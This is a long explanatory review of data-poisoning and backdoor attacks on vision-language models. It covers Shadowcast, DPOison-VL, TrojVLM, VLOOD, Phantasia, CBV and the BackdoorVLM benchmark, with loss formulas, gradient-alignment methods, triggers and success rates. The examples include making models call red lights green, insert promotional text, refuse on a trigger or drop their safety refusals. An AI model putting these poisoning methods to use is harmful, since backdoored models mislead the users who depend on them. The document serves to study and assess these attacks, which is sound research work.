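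An adapted version of Shadowcast also performed weakly in Jian and Yang's tests. They applied its method of matching vectors to preference data and used it as a baseline for their own attack. One task used the Trump and Biden photos from the original study, so the two concepts were as close as before, yet the baseline succeeded only 12.5% of the time. It did even worse at making the model call red cars blue (1.8%) and red traffic lights green (2.2%).

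| | Xu and colleagues | *BackdoorVLM* | Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | Trump is Biden | A car is a banana | Trump is Biden |
| Model | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL-2B |
| Clean examples | 3,500 descriptions | 20,000 instruction examples | 12,283 preference pairs |
| Poisoned examples | Just over 50 (1.4%) | About 200 (1%) | About 246 (2%) |
| Training | LoRA | All of the language model and connector | DPO with LoRA |
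| Success | Over 95% | 0.0% | 12.5% |

Jian and Yang attribute the weakness to preference tuning, in which the meanings of the responses are finer-grained than class labels. The model may also have contributed. If the poisoned photo matched only the final vectors of Qwen3-VL's encoder, features from the encoder's other levels could still have revealed the photo's actual content. In any case, a distant target can't be the only reason Shadowcast fails.

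Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report much higher success rates for Shadowcast, which they used as a baseline in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*. On LLaVA, it succeeded for 84.1% to 88.6% of captions, depending on the dataset, and for 86.5% of answers to visual questions. On BLIP-2, an older VLM, it reached 92.6% for visual questions. However, Shen and colleagues counted an output as a success if it contained text chosen in advance, such as a fixed phrase inserted into a caption, whether or not the model mistook one thing for another.

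Shen and colleagues also treat Shadowcast's faint pixel changes as a trigger. They report that attacks with image triggers collapsed when they ran the test images through an autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a picture but loses fine detail. Cleaning the test images can only stop an attack if those images were altered, which suggests that their version of Shadowcast depended on altered photos at the time of use. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, asked their models about unaltered photos. Shen and colleagues' high figures are therefore evidence about backdoors and do little to confirm that Shadowcast harms people who upload ordinary pictures.

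Another of their tests used ordinary pictures. They removed the training examples that mentioned cats, adapted the baselines by replacing "dog" with "cat" in the training text, and checked whether the models stopped recognising cats. Shadowcast scored between 4.0% and 21.0%, compared with 0.0% to 4.0% for a clean model. This doesn't count heavily against the original result either, because Shadowcast normally works by matching photos of the thing the model is supposed to misidentify.

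The original finding holds for closely related concepts, a small training set and LoRA, and Xu and colleagues showed it on two models. None of the researchers in these studies repeated it with a closely related pair of concepts in a large instruction-tuning set full of correct examples.

### Poisoned photos with correct preferences

DPOison-VL targets preference tuning. A training example might pair a photo of Joe Biden with the question "Who is this person?", a chosen response that names Biden and a rejected response that names Trump. A human annotator would agree with that preference. The attacker changes only the photo's pixels, within the same 3% limit as Shadowcast. After training on enough of these examples, the model identifies an unaltered photo of Trump as Biden.

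Shadowcast makes two photos look alike to the encoder. DPOison-VL instead makes training on one photo have the effect that the attacker wants on answers about another. Jian and Yang measure that effect with a margin averaged over $M$ unaltered photos of Trump:

$$\mathcal{T}(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\left[s_\theta^{\text{corr}}(z_t) - s_\theta^{\text{adv}}(z_t)\right]$$

$\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $z_t$ is one photo with its question and two possible answers. The two $s$ terms are the log-probabilities of the correct answer ("Trump") and the attacker's answer ("Biden"), adjusted for length so that longer answers aren't penalised. When $\mathcal{T}$ is positive, the correct answer scores higher on average, and the attacker wants to make $\mathcal{T}$ negative.

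In principle, the attacker could alter the Biden photos slightly, fully train a model on them, measure $\mathcal{T}$ and try again. This would take far too much computing, so Jian and Yang use gradients to approximate all of training by one step. The gradient of a quantity is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each showing how much the quantity would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training lowers a loss by moving the parameters in the direction opposite to the loss's gradient.

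Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the margin, $g_c$ for the gradient of the loss on clean examples, $g_p$ for the gradient of the loss on poisoned examples and $\eta$ for the size of the step. If training starts at parameters $\theta_0$ and one step takes it to $\theta'$, then

$$\mathcal{T}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{T}(\theta_0) - \eta \langle g_t,\; g_c + g_p \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large and positive when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. The attacker can't change $g_c$, but altering the Biden photos changes $g_p$. If $g_p$ points the same way as $g_t$, the training step that teaches the model to prefer the correct answer for a Biden photo also lowers the margin for Trump photos. Researchers call this gradient alignment.

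Suppose a model has just two parameters and, again using invented numbers, $g_t$ is (2, 1). An unaltered Biden photo gives $g_p$ = (1, −2). The inner product is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0, so training on the photo doesn't change the margin. An altered photo gives $g_p$ = (2, 0.5) and an inner product of 4.5. With a step size of 0.1, the poisoned part of each step lowers the margin by 0.45. If the gradients stayed the same, a margin of 1.8 would fall to zero after four steps.

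The gradients change during training because each step changes the parameters. Jian and Yang prove that the margin will still turn negative if the initial alignment is strong enough to outweigh this drift. Their proof assumes smooth functions and plain gradient descent, but their experiments, like much practical training, used the AdamW optimiser. The proof therefore explains why the method can work, but how often it works has to be measured in experiments.

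### Red lights called green

Jian and Yang tested three false answers on models from two open-weight families, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. For each task, they altered a pool of about 1,100 to 1,200 preference pairs, estimated how much each pair would lower the margin, and added the pairs with the largest estimated effect to the 12,283 clean pairs. They then tested the trained model on 200 new, unaltered photos. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-2B, the smaller of the two Qwen models, averaged over three runs.

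| False answer | Poison rate | Clean data | Random pixel changes | DPOison-VL | Swapped preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump is Biden | 2% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
| A red car is blue | 5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| A red traffic light is green | 2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

Random changes of the same maximum size, the most informative control in the table, had almost no effect, so neither the extra preference pairs nor slight noise in the pictures can explain the false answers. Most of the attack's effect comes from the calculated changes. Even when Jian and Yang picked altered pairs at random rather than the best ones, the attack succeeded 74.2%, 59.5% and 91.8% of the time. In the last column, the attacker openly marks the wrong response as better on photos of Trump, red cars or red lights. DPOison-VL keeps every preference label correct, yet it came close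 to that much cruder attack on all three tasks and slightly exceeded it on the cars.

Jian and Yang's headline figure of up to 98% success with 2% poison (about 246 preference pairs) comes from the traffic-light task, the most favourable case. The car-colour task needed about 614 pairs to reach 66.5%. A language model, GPT-6-luna, judged whether each answer was a success. Jian and Yang got similar rates when they read the answers themselves (79.5%, 67.0% and 95.5%).

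The traffic-light error is also the most dangerous in either study. Blind people already take photos to ask what is in front of them, as the questions in VizWiz show. A poisoned assistant could tell a blind user that a red light is green, and the user could not check the photo. The same model still recognised green lights correctly in 97.2% of the test photos, and its scores on VizWiz and GQA did not fall substantially. A tester would have to ask specifically about red lights to find the fault.

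A larger model wasn't reliably safer. At the same 5% poison rate, Qwen3-VL-8B, which has about four times as many parameters, called red cars blue 86.0% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the smaller model, but the traffic-light attack worked better on the smaller model. Longer training did not remove the effect. In a run with 8% poison, the attack's success rate on the Trump and traffic-light tasks was high after two passes through the data and stayed high through five. On car colours, it peaked after two passes and then declined moderately.

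Jian and Yang also repeated the junk-food task from Shadowcast. With 2% poison, Qwen3-VL-2B called the food healthy 97.0% of the time, Qwen3-VL-8B 87.0% and InternVL3.5-8B 48.5%. With 5%, the rates were 97.5%, 98.0% and 73.5%. This is good evidence that poisoning can produce misleading accounts without the older LLaVA model or Shadowcast's method. But Jian and Yang give no rate for a clean model on this task, and the video-game result shows why that comparison is useful.

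Both studies call their altered photos imperceptible, but neither tested whether people could spot them. Xu and colleagues print examples that look almost identical to the clean photos. Jian and Yang rely on standard measures of image similarity and on GPT-6-luna to judge whether the content was still the same. A person skimming a dataset would probably miss alterations this small, but it is less certain that an annotator looking for them would.

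### What the attacker has to know

A DPOison-VL attacker needs the complete model, as it stands just before preference tuning, to calculate the gradients. Shadowcast requires only the vision encoder. Jian and Yang argue that assuming access to the complete model is reasonable for open-weight models, since an attacker can download the same starting weights as the developer.

To test the attack when the attacker's model differs from the one being trained, they made poisoned photos with Qwen3-VL-2B and used them to train three other models. The table shows how often each model then gave the false answer. After training on the same preference pairs with unaltered photos, none of the rates exceeded 0.5%.

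| Model trained on the photos | Trump is Biden | A red car is blue | A red traffic light is green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.0% | 15.0% | 42.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.5% | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 20.5% | 15.5% | 59.0% |

The attack succeeds much less often than when the attacker has the target model's weights, even if the target is a larger model of the same family. Its success rate is still far above the baseline, and an assistant that calls 42% of red lights green is unsafe. The figures for Trump on the InternVL models are harder to interpret because these models often refuse to identify people. The poisoned InternVL3.5-8B recognised Biden in only 12.0% of his own photos, so it named him about as often when he wasn't in the picture as when he was. Its refusals may have hidden some of the poison's effect.

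The applicable results depend on how a developer trains its model. A company that runs DPO directly on a public Qwen3-VL model gives the attacker everything the attack requires. A company that first does its own visual instruction tuning starts DPO from private weights, so an attacker would have to substitute the nearest public model. That substitute would probably resemble the private model more closely than Qwen3-VL-2B resembles InternVL, so the attack might succeed more often than in the transfer tests, though Jian and Yang did not test this case.

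## Captions and answers altered by a hidden trigger

Unlike Shadowcast and DPOison-VL, which work on ordinary questions, a backdoor needs a trigger. Researchers have given the attacker increasing control over what a backdoored model writes. In 2024, the attacker could insert one fixed phrase into a caption. By August 2026, the attacker could choose a new caption after the model had finished training.

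### A fixed phrase inside an accurate caption

Older backdoors in captioning models usually replaced the whole caption. In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to add false text while keeping the description of the picture accurate. When a picture contains their trigger, a small added pattern, the model describes the picture but also includes text the attacker chose in advance. They tested three texts: the word "banana", a boast that the attack had worked, and an invented web address.

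TrojVLM is a training-level attack. The attacker adds the trigger to the images in part of the training data and inserts the chosen text at a random place in each of their correct captions. The attacker then trains only the connector, leaving the vision encoder and language model unchanged.

This training combines two losses. Write $D$ for the clean examples and $\tilde D$ for the triggered ones, and let $\ell$ be $-\log p(y \mid x, I)$ divided by the number of tokens in the caption. The language-modelling loss is

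$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = \operatorname{mean}_{D}(\ell) + \operatorname{mean}_{\tilde D}(\ell)$$

This is ordinary VLM training, except that it averages the loss separately over clean and triggered examples. If one example in ten carries the trigger, each triggered example counts nine times as much as a clean one.

A caption with a stray phrase in the middle is a strange sentence, and training on many of them can damage the model's command of ordinary language. With the language-modelling loss alone, Lyu and colleagues saw nonsense such as "eating a spoon", or the planted text repeated over and over. They therefore added a semantic-preservation loss:

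$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}} = -\operatorname{mean}_{D}(s) - \operatorname{mean}_{\tilde D}(s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(\hat e_t, e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of the correct token at position $t$, and $\hat e_t$ is the embedding that the model predicts. If the correct word is "dog", the language-modelling loss depends only on the probability of "dog", while the semantic-preservation loss depends on how close the prediction is to "dog" in meaning. A prediction near "puppy", with a cosine of 0.8, therefore gives a lower semantic-preservation loss than one near "spoon", with a cosine of 0.1 (invented figures). The attacker minimises the sum of the two losses.

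Lyu and colleagues mainly tested BLIP-2. When images contained the trigger, the planted text appeared in 97.6% to 99.7% of captions on three datasets (Flickr8k, Flickr30k and COCO) and in 97.5% to 99.7% of answers on two visual question datasets (OK-VQA and VQAv2). The attack also worked on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, with success rates of 95.6% to 98.6%.

To check the rest of the caption, the researchers deleted the planted text and computed CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches human-written ones. On Flickr8k, the clean model scored 113.5 on ordinary images, and the backdoored models scored 114.3 to 116.5 on triggered ones. The description around the planted phrase was therefore still accurate, but the scores don't measure the quality of the full caption the user would see, which includes the phrase.

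Six other attacks served as baselines, and several of them inserted the text just as reliably. On Flickr8k, Blended and an adapted version of Shadowcast both succeeded every time, but their captions scored only 4.5 and 3.9 on CIDEr. BadNet, designed for image classifiers, succeeded 98.0% of the time and scored 101.5. Planting a phrase is therefore fairly easy, and the methods differ mostly in how much of the description they preserve. Removing the semantic-preservation loss had a modest effect, lowering CIDEr on Flickr8k by 2.3 to 5.9 points and the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

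### A backdoor added without the original training data

TrojVLM assumes that the attacker has the developer's training data. Someone who downloads a finished model, adds a backdoor and republishes it usually won't have that data. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents VLOOD, an attack designed for this case. The attacker uses 3,000 image-text pairs from a different public dataset, plus a copy of each with the trigger added.

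Training on unfamiliar data with the language-modelling loss alone produced a backdoor that leaked. The model wrote the planted sentence, "bad model with backdoor injection", for nearly every triggered image, but also for 62.7% of ordinary ones. Any operator would notice that. VLOOD therefore adds three things to the training:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CKP}}) + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{triggered}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CCP}})$$

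$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{triggered}}$ are the clean and triggered parts of the language-modelling loss. The clean-knowledge term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CKP}}$, grows when the backdoored model's output probabilities for an ordinary image differ from those of the original model. The consistency term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCP}}$, serves a similar purpose to TrojVLM's semantic-preservation loss but applies only to triggered images. The weight $\lambda$ changes during training. If the model does better on clean examples than on triggered ones, $\lambda$ rises and the triggered examples count for more.

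The table gives the effect of each addition on Flickr8k, where the clean model had a CIDEr score of 113.5.

| Training | Planted text, triggered images | Planted text, ordinary images | CIDEr, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-modelling loss only | 99.9% | 62.7% | 111.9 |
| With the clean-knowledge term | 0.0% | 0.0% | 114.0 |
| With the consistency term | 99.9% | 85.2% | 107.6 |
| With the changing weight | 99.9% | 0.0% | 104.0 |
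| All three (VLOOD) | 99.9% | 0.0% | 115.0 |

Used alone, the clean-knowledge term erased the backdoor and the consistency term made the leak worse. The changing weight stopped the leak but made ordinary captions less accurate. Only the combination produced a reliable backdoor without visibly reducing caption quality.

Across the three captioning datasets, the VLOOD attack on BLIP-2 succeeded for 99.7% to 99.9% of triggered images. It reached 99.9% on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. The baseline attacks were easier to notice under the same conditions. BadNet, for example, put the planted text into 32.8% of captions for COCO images without the trigger.

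VLOOD was less well hidden in question answering. It succeeded on 97.7% of triggered OK-VQA questions and 98.3% of triggered VQAv2 questions, but the model's accuracy score on ordinary questions fell from 45.0 to 39.4 on OK-VQA and from 66.1 to 60.9 on VQAv2. A user who compared the republished model with the original on a standard test would see the drop but could not tell from the scores what had caused it.

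### A fluent answer to the attacker's question

A fixed phrase appears in the same form every time and rarely suits the sentence around it, so it can be filtered out. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) ran the outputs through a filter that deletes words that make a sentence improbable. TrojVLM's success rate fell from 98.2% to 1.8%, and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%.

Phantasia, their own attack from April 2026, plants no phrase. When the image carries the trigger, the model ignores the user's question and answers one that the attacker chose before training. If $f$ is the backdoored model, $\tilde I$ the triggered version of photo $I$, $x$ the user's question and $x^*$ the attacker's, the aim is

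$$f(\tilde I, x) = f(I, x^*)$$

The answer depends on what is in the photo, so it differs from one picture to the next and reads naturally.

Tran and Nguyen train two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns to answer the attacker's question about triggered images. The student is given the same images with the user's question and is trained to match the teacher's answer. Two extra losses bring the student's word probabilities, and the parts of the image it draws on, closer to the teacher's. The attacker publishes the student. The attacker needs full control of the training but not much data. About 1,000 poisoned examples were enough, and 3,000 barely improved the results.

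In the captioning tests, the attacker requested an advertising slogan inspired by the scene. In the question-answering tests, the attacker's request was "What colors are most prominent in this image?" The researchers ran the main experiments on BLIP, a small, older VLM, and repeated some on BLIP-2 and LLaVA.

In the captioning tests, an automatic judge classified every output for a triggered image as following the attacker's request, but the attack success rate was only 20.42% on Flickr8k and 12.95% on Flickr30k. Tran and Nguyen based that rate on how similar each output was to a reference slogan. Many different slogans can suit one picture, so the rate probably understates the attacker's control. Questions about colours have fewer good answers, and the success rate for them was higher, at 55.18% on VQAv2 and 73.07% on OK-VQA. The other two models had lower rates on OK-VQA, with 68.50% for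 BLIP-2 and 43.12% for LLaVA, the most modern of the three.

Tran and Nguyen also trained four older attacks, including TrojVLM and VLOOD, to answer the same hidden questions. All four succeeded on the slogan request every time. On OK-VQA, a version of BadNet reached 72.66%, less than half a percentage point below Phantasia. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from training on answers to another question rather than from the teacher and student. The gap was wider for some hidden questions, and in captioning it reached 22.82 percentage points.

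### Which of these a user would notice

The table shows what a user might read after photographing a burger with a glass of cola behind it. The outputs are invented, except for VLOOD's planted sentence.

| Request | Hidden behaviour | Output |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe this photo." | None | "A burger on a white plate with a glass of cola behind it." |
| "Describe this photo." | Inserts a fixed sentence | "A burger on a white plate bad model with backdoor injection with a glass of cola behind it." |
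| "Describe this photo." | Writes a slogan instead | "Big taste, no waiting." |
| "What is closest to me?" | None | "A burger." |
| "What is closest to me?" | Names the second-closest object | "A glass of cola." |

Nearly anyone would notice the inserted sentence, and could still learn from the rest of the caption what was in the photo. A web address or a line of advertising in the same place would be less jarring, because many people are used to adverts in apps. Some users might follow the link.

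The slogan is fluent but doesn't describe the photo. A user would probably assume the assistant had made a mistake and ask again. If the photo still contained the trigger, the next answer would also be a slogan.

The last answer is the hardest to catch. It is short, sensible and about something in the photo, so only a person who can check the scene will know it is wrong. The deception works only if the attacker's question calls for the same sort of answer as the user's. If a user asked "What is closest to me?" and the model replied "brown and white", for example, the model would look broken.

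Tran and Nguyen give the example of a self-driving car that is told the second-closest object when it needs the nearest one to avoid a collision. They also imagine a robot whose hidden instruction is to throw an object towards the user. Both examples are hypothetical, and the experiments used only captions and questions about photographs.

### A caption chosen after training

With TrojVLM, VLOOD and Phantasia, the attacker must choose a phrase or question before training, and would have to poison and train the model again to change it. Lin, Jin and colleagues removed this restriction in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (August 2026).

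Each poisoned example has a small second picture inside the main one and a caption that describes only the small picture. Because the inset varies between examples, the model learns a general rule to describe whatever the inset shows, rather than memorising one phrase. After training, the attacker chooses a caption, finds or generates a matching picture, and uses it as the inset. A photo of a burger with a small picture of a boat inset would then get the caption "a boat on a lake".

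A visible inset would reveal the attack, so Lin and colleagues replace it with faint noise or a meaningless-looking patch that has nearly the same effect on a vision encoder. The attack is data-level, and making the noise or patch requires a public vision encoder but no access to the poisoned model.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL and MiniGPT-v2 on 3,500 captioned images, some of which they had poisoned. They then tested the models on new photos from Flickr8k and Flickr30k with insets that had not appeared in training. They counted an output as a success if its meaning was close enough to the attacker's caption.

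On Flickr8k, visible insets succeeded 92.00% of the time with LLaVA-1.6. That figure exaggerates the backdoor's effect, because a clean model also tends to mention a picture it can see and met the same standard 43.33% of the time. The disguised versions are better evidence. With LLaVA-1.6, the patch and the stronger of two noise levels succeeded 86.00% to 89.33% of the time, compared with 2.00% or less for a clean model. The rates for the other two models were 77.67% to 85.67%. The fainter noise was less reliable, succeeding 69.00% of the time on Flickr8k with LLaVA-1.6.

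Lin and colleagues also compared their attack with older attacks that they extended to several triggers and captions. "Known" captions appeared in the poisoned data and "new" ones did not.

| Attack | Known captions | New captions |
|---|---|---|
| TrojVLM, extended to several targets | 97.57% | 0.00% |
| MTAttack | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| IAG, stronger of two versions | 98.00% | 49.67% |
| Lin and colleagues, visible inset | 97.29% | 92.00% |
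| Lin and colleagues, stronger noise | 90.57% | 86.00% |

Models poisoned with TrojVLM or MTAttack, which plants several trigger-and-text pairs at once, only output text that the attacker trained them to produce. IAG, an attack designed to mislead models that locate objects in pictures, builds a trigger from the wording of the request. It carries over to new captions about half the time.

In a more realistic test, the researchers took 200 captions from Flickr8k, generated an image from each, and made disguised triggers from those images. The patches succeeded 89.15% of the time and the stronger noise 83.68%, so an attacker doesn't need a real photograph of the scene.

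The word "arbitrarily" in the title is still broader than what these tests covered. The captions described everyday scenes, and the method relies on a picture that conveys the caption. A boat on a lake is easy to draw, but it would probably be much harder to find a picture that made the model write a particular web address or the claim that a certain medicine is safe.

### Poisoned images with truthful captions

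The poisoned examples for TrojVLM, VLOOD and the programmable backdoor are all dirty-label. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, May 2026) leaves every caption unchanged and alters only the images. It is a data-level attack, and it assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the model that will be trained on the data.

The attacker wants the model to write "dog" when a triggered picture shows people. To do this, the attacker uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw part of a training picture of a dog so that it still shows a dog but picks up features of a triggered picture. As with Shadowcast, training then links those features to the picture's truthful caption. Redrawing the most important part of the picture also avoids the specks of noise that older methods left in the background.

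With 5% of the training data poisoned, CBV succeeded on 83.83% to 87.71% of triggered COCO images across LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2, Qwen2.5-VL and InstructBLIP. On VQAv2 questions, the range was 83.58% to 85.87%. In one example, the backdoored LLaVA describes three people at a dining table as three dogs sharing a meal. With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded about 60% of the time.

Five clean-label methods from image and video classification reached at most 15% on the same tasks. Guo and colleagues suggest that those methods transfer too little of a picture's content to affect a full description. Four dirty-label attacks on VLMs, including TrojVLM, did slightly better than CBV, at 88% to 95%, but their poison is easier to spot. The models also became somewhat worse at ordinary captions. LLaVA's CIDEr score, for instance, fell from 131.20 to 121.08, about the same as after TrojVLM.

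Guo and colleagues classify Shadowcast as a dirty-label attack because its attacker writes new text for the pictures, even though that text is truthful. Unlike Shadowcast, CBV can poison a dataset whose captions are already fixed.

### Models that produce pictures as well as text

Some newer models generate both images and text as one sequence of tokens. In *Token by Token, Compromised* (May 2026), Braun, Grebe and colleagues showed that a backdoor in such a model can spread from one kind of output to the other. If a user asks for a picture and happens to include the trigger, which can be a common word such as "cool", the model draws the picture with a brand's logo in it. The picture then becomes part of the context for the text that follows, and the logo causes the model to write a sentence praising the brand.

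An attacker who can only supply data creates this chain with two sets of examples. One pairs requests containing the trigger word with pictures that show the logo, and the other pairs those pictures with the promotional text. The model joins the two links when it generates a reply. Poisoning 1% of the training samples was enough to establish the chain, and the attack had an average success rate of 63.1% on the model Janus-Pro. In a separate attack where the attacker controlled the training of another model, Liquid, 55% of outputs carried matching promotional or ideological content in picture and text. Because the models differ, these rates don't show that supplying data works better than controlling the training.

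Both rates are lower than TrojVLM's, but the harm could reach more people because many users type the trigger word "cool" by chance, while TrojVLM's pattern has to be added to a photo deliberately. With a trigger that common, there is little difference between a backdoored model and one that fails on ordinary requests. Braun and colleagues also argue that people find a message more believable when the picture and the text agree.

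### Whether the output was "inappropriate"

The word "banana" is out of place in a caption about a football match but inoffensive, and the same is true of VLOOD's planted sentence. Researchers use stand-ins like these to demonstrate control over the text because they are easy to count and harmless to read.

More offensive text might work equally well, because TrojVLM's losses treat the planted text as a string of tokens, whatever it means. The word, the boast and the web address succeeded on Flickr8k at almost the same rates (97.6%, 97.9% and 98.8%), although they differ a lot in length and form. An insult of similar length would probably do about as well on BLIP-2. The result is less certain for a chat model trained to avoid abusive language, or for a service that filters its outputs, because an experiment with a harmless word like "banana" can't test either safeguard.

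Some attacks used content closer to real harm. Tran and Nguyen mention earlier work that made models write "I want to destroy the world", which is alarming but not aimed at anyone. Phantasia's slogans have the form of advertising, though they don't promote a particular company. Calling people dogs could be a serious insult, especially if the people in the photo saw the caption, but Guo and colleagues treated it as a swap of one object for another. They counted how often the word "dog" appeared, so their success rate doesn't measure offence.

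Braun and colleagues used the most realistic content. Their targets included McDonald's branding, a made-up pear logo, the anarchy symbol and the rainbow flag, and they made Liquid add smoking to pictures. The planted text praised or promoted what the picture showed. This is direct evidence that a backdoor can produce unwanted promotion, including for a real company. *BackdoorVLM* allows a broader comparison because it tests five kinds of harmful output.

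## Five kinds of harmful output compared: BackdoorVLM

The backdoor experiments on captions used different models, datasets and definitions of success, so we can't tell from them whether a false label is harder to plant than an advertisement. *BackdoorVLM* compares such harms under one protocol. Researchers at Fudan University and two other universities ran 12 attacks on two open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

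### The data and the scoring

The 20,000 clean training examples are a mix of COCO captions, VQAv2 questions with answers, and dialogues from LLaVA's own instruction data. The main comparison uses roughly 200 poisoned examples (1%), each with a trigger in the input and an altered response. The researchers trained the language model and connector but kept the vision encoder frozen. They then tested each model with and without the trigger, using varied questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about new photos.

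In targeted refusal, the model gives a fixed refusal whatever the question. Malicious injection leaves the answer intact and adds the attacker's text at the end. Concept substitution swaps one thing for another in an otherwise fluent answer, and perceptual hijack makes the model treat every triggered photo as the same unrelated picture. In the fifth category, jailbreak, the model stops refusing harmful requests when the trigger is present.

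The table gives an example of each of the first four, from *BackdoorVLM*.

| Harm | Normal answer | Answer with the trigger | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | The bird's belly is brown | An apology for not being able to follow the instruction | The exact refusal sentence |
| Malicious injection | An elephant is washing her calf | The same description, then "Bad model with backdoor injection." | An answer that ends with that exact phrase |
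| Concept substitution | A car is stopped at the intersection | A banana is stopped at the traffic light | "Banana" in place of "car" |
| Perceptual hijack | The dog's fur is dyed a bright colour | There is no dog, and the picture is the Mona Lisa | An answer that names the Mona Lisa |

The scoring is strict for refusals, because a model that refuses in its own words counts as a failure. But the refusal is also easy to learn, since every poisoned example contains the same sentence. Replacing "car" with "banana" is harder, because the model has to recognise a car and change one word in a sentence that differs from photo to photo. The differences in scores between the harms therefore partly reflect how difficult the researchers made each task.

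### Large gaps between harms and triggers

According to the benchmark's summary, backdoors involving text succeed more than 90% of the time on most tasks at a 1% poison rate. The full results vary much more than this suggests. Each cell below gives the success rate when the trigger is present, first for LLaVA and then for Qwen. The table omits Shadowcast, which failed on both models, and the attacks that combine text and image triggers.

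| Trigger | Refusal (%) | Injection (%) | Concept substitution (%) | Perceptual hijack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unusual word | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 98.4 / 99.0 |
| Several unusual words | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 61.2 / 69.8 | 98.1 / 97.6 |
| An ordinary sentence | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 53.1 / 18.2 | 99.7 / 99.6 |
| A small patch on the photo | 0.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 19.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 |
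| A faint wave pattern | 0.0 / 14.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 25.1 / 23.4 | 8.6 / 4.5 |
| A second picture blended into the photo | 97.3 / 64.3 | 93.5 / 29.9 | 70.2 / 36.3 | 93.8 / 72.2 |
| A set picture in place of the photo | 99.9 / 94.9 | not tested | not tested | 98.9 / 79.1 |

With a text trigger, three of the four harms occurred almost every time. The fourth, concept substitution, occurred 53% to 73% of the time on LLaVA and as little as 18.2% of the time on Qwen. Correct descriptions of cars in the training data also hindered this substitution.

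After training with the small patch, LLaVA falsely answered "banana" to 17.1% of car questions with the patch and 11.2% without it, whereas the original model never did. It had apparently learned to call cars bananas sometimes, but not to do so only when the patch was present. An attacker would consider this backdoor a failure, but the model would still give false answers to people who had never seen the trigger.

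Among the image triggers, the blended picture worked far better than the patch. The researchers suggest that a model can more easily link a change over a large area to a response. Their maps of the encoder's attention on two photos show it concentrated on the patch but spread out over the blended picture, so part of the blended picture may be enough to set off the backdoor. The wave pattern also covers the entire photo but did little better than the patch, so size can't be the whole explanation. The researchers attribute the wave pattern's poor result to the models' robustness to this type of pattern.

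### Why a word outweighs a picture

Four of the attacks train the model on a text trigger and an image trigger together, but the models responded almost entirely to the text. When LLaVA had been trained to refuse in response to an unusual word plus a patch, the word alone produced the refusal every time and the patch alone never did. This should make the backdoor easier to set off by accident than if it required both triggers.

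Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, use a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, to divide the credit between two triggers. If $v$ is the strength of the backdoor's effect, $T$ the text trigger and $I$ the image trigger, the text trigger's contribution is

$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(T) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(T, I) - v(I)\big]$$

The text trigger's contribution is the average of what it adds by itself and what it adds when the image trigger is already present. The formula for the image trigger swaps $T$ and $I$. Under one of the combined attacks in *BackdoorVLM*, LLaVA called cars bananas 0.1% of the time with no trigger, 47.7% with the text alone, 8.3% with the image alone and 62.5% with both. The text's contribution is therefore (47.6 + 54.2) / 2, or 50.9 percentage points, and the image's is 11.5. Even in the task where the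 image mattered most, the text accounted for about four fifths of the total contribution.

Wang and colleagues applied the formula to a model that edits photos according to written instructions, measuring how closely each output resembled the attacker's target. The text trigger's contribution ranged from 0.74 to 1.00, and the image trigger's from 0.004 to 0.14. In tests on robot-control models, *AttackVLA* (2025) found that a text trigger succeeded 66.68% of the time on average, a visual trigger 46.21% and the two together 58.40%, so adding the visual trigger to the text trigger made the attack less successful.

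*BackdoorVLM* suggests that this happens because VLMs are more sensitive to written instructions than to visual features. It argues that once a model has linked the word to the planted response, it stops learning from the image. The training loss helps explain why. If the word alone gives the planted response a probability of 0.99 (an invented figure), the loss is only about 0.01, and learning the patch as well would hardly reduce it.

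If this account is right, an image trigger should work better when it doesn't have to compete with a trigger word, and Wang and colleagues found that it did. When they trained their editing model with image triggers alone, the attacks succeeded 61% to 78% of the time, compared with 99.6% for text triggers alone. They suggest that text produces stronger and more consistent gradients, so the model learns to rely on it first.

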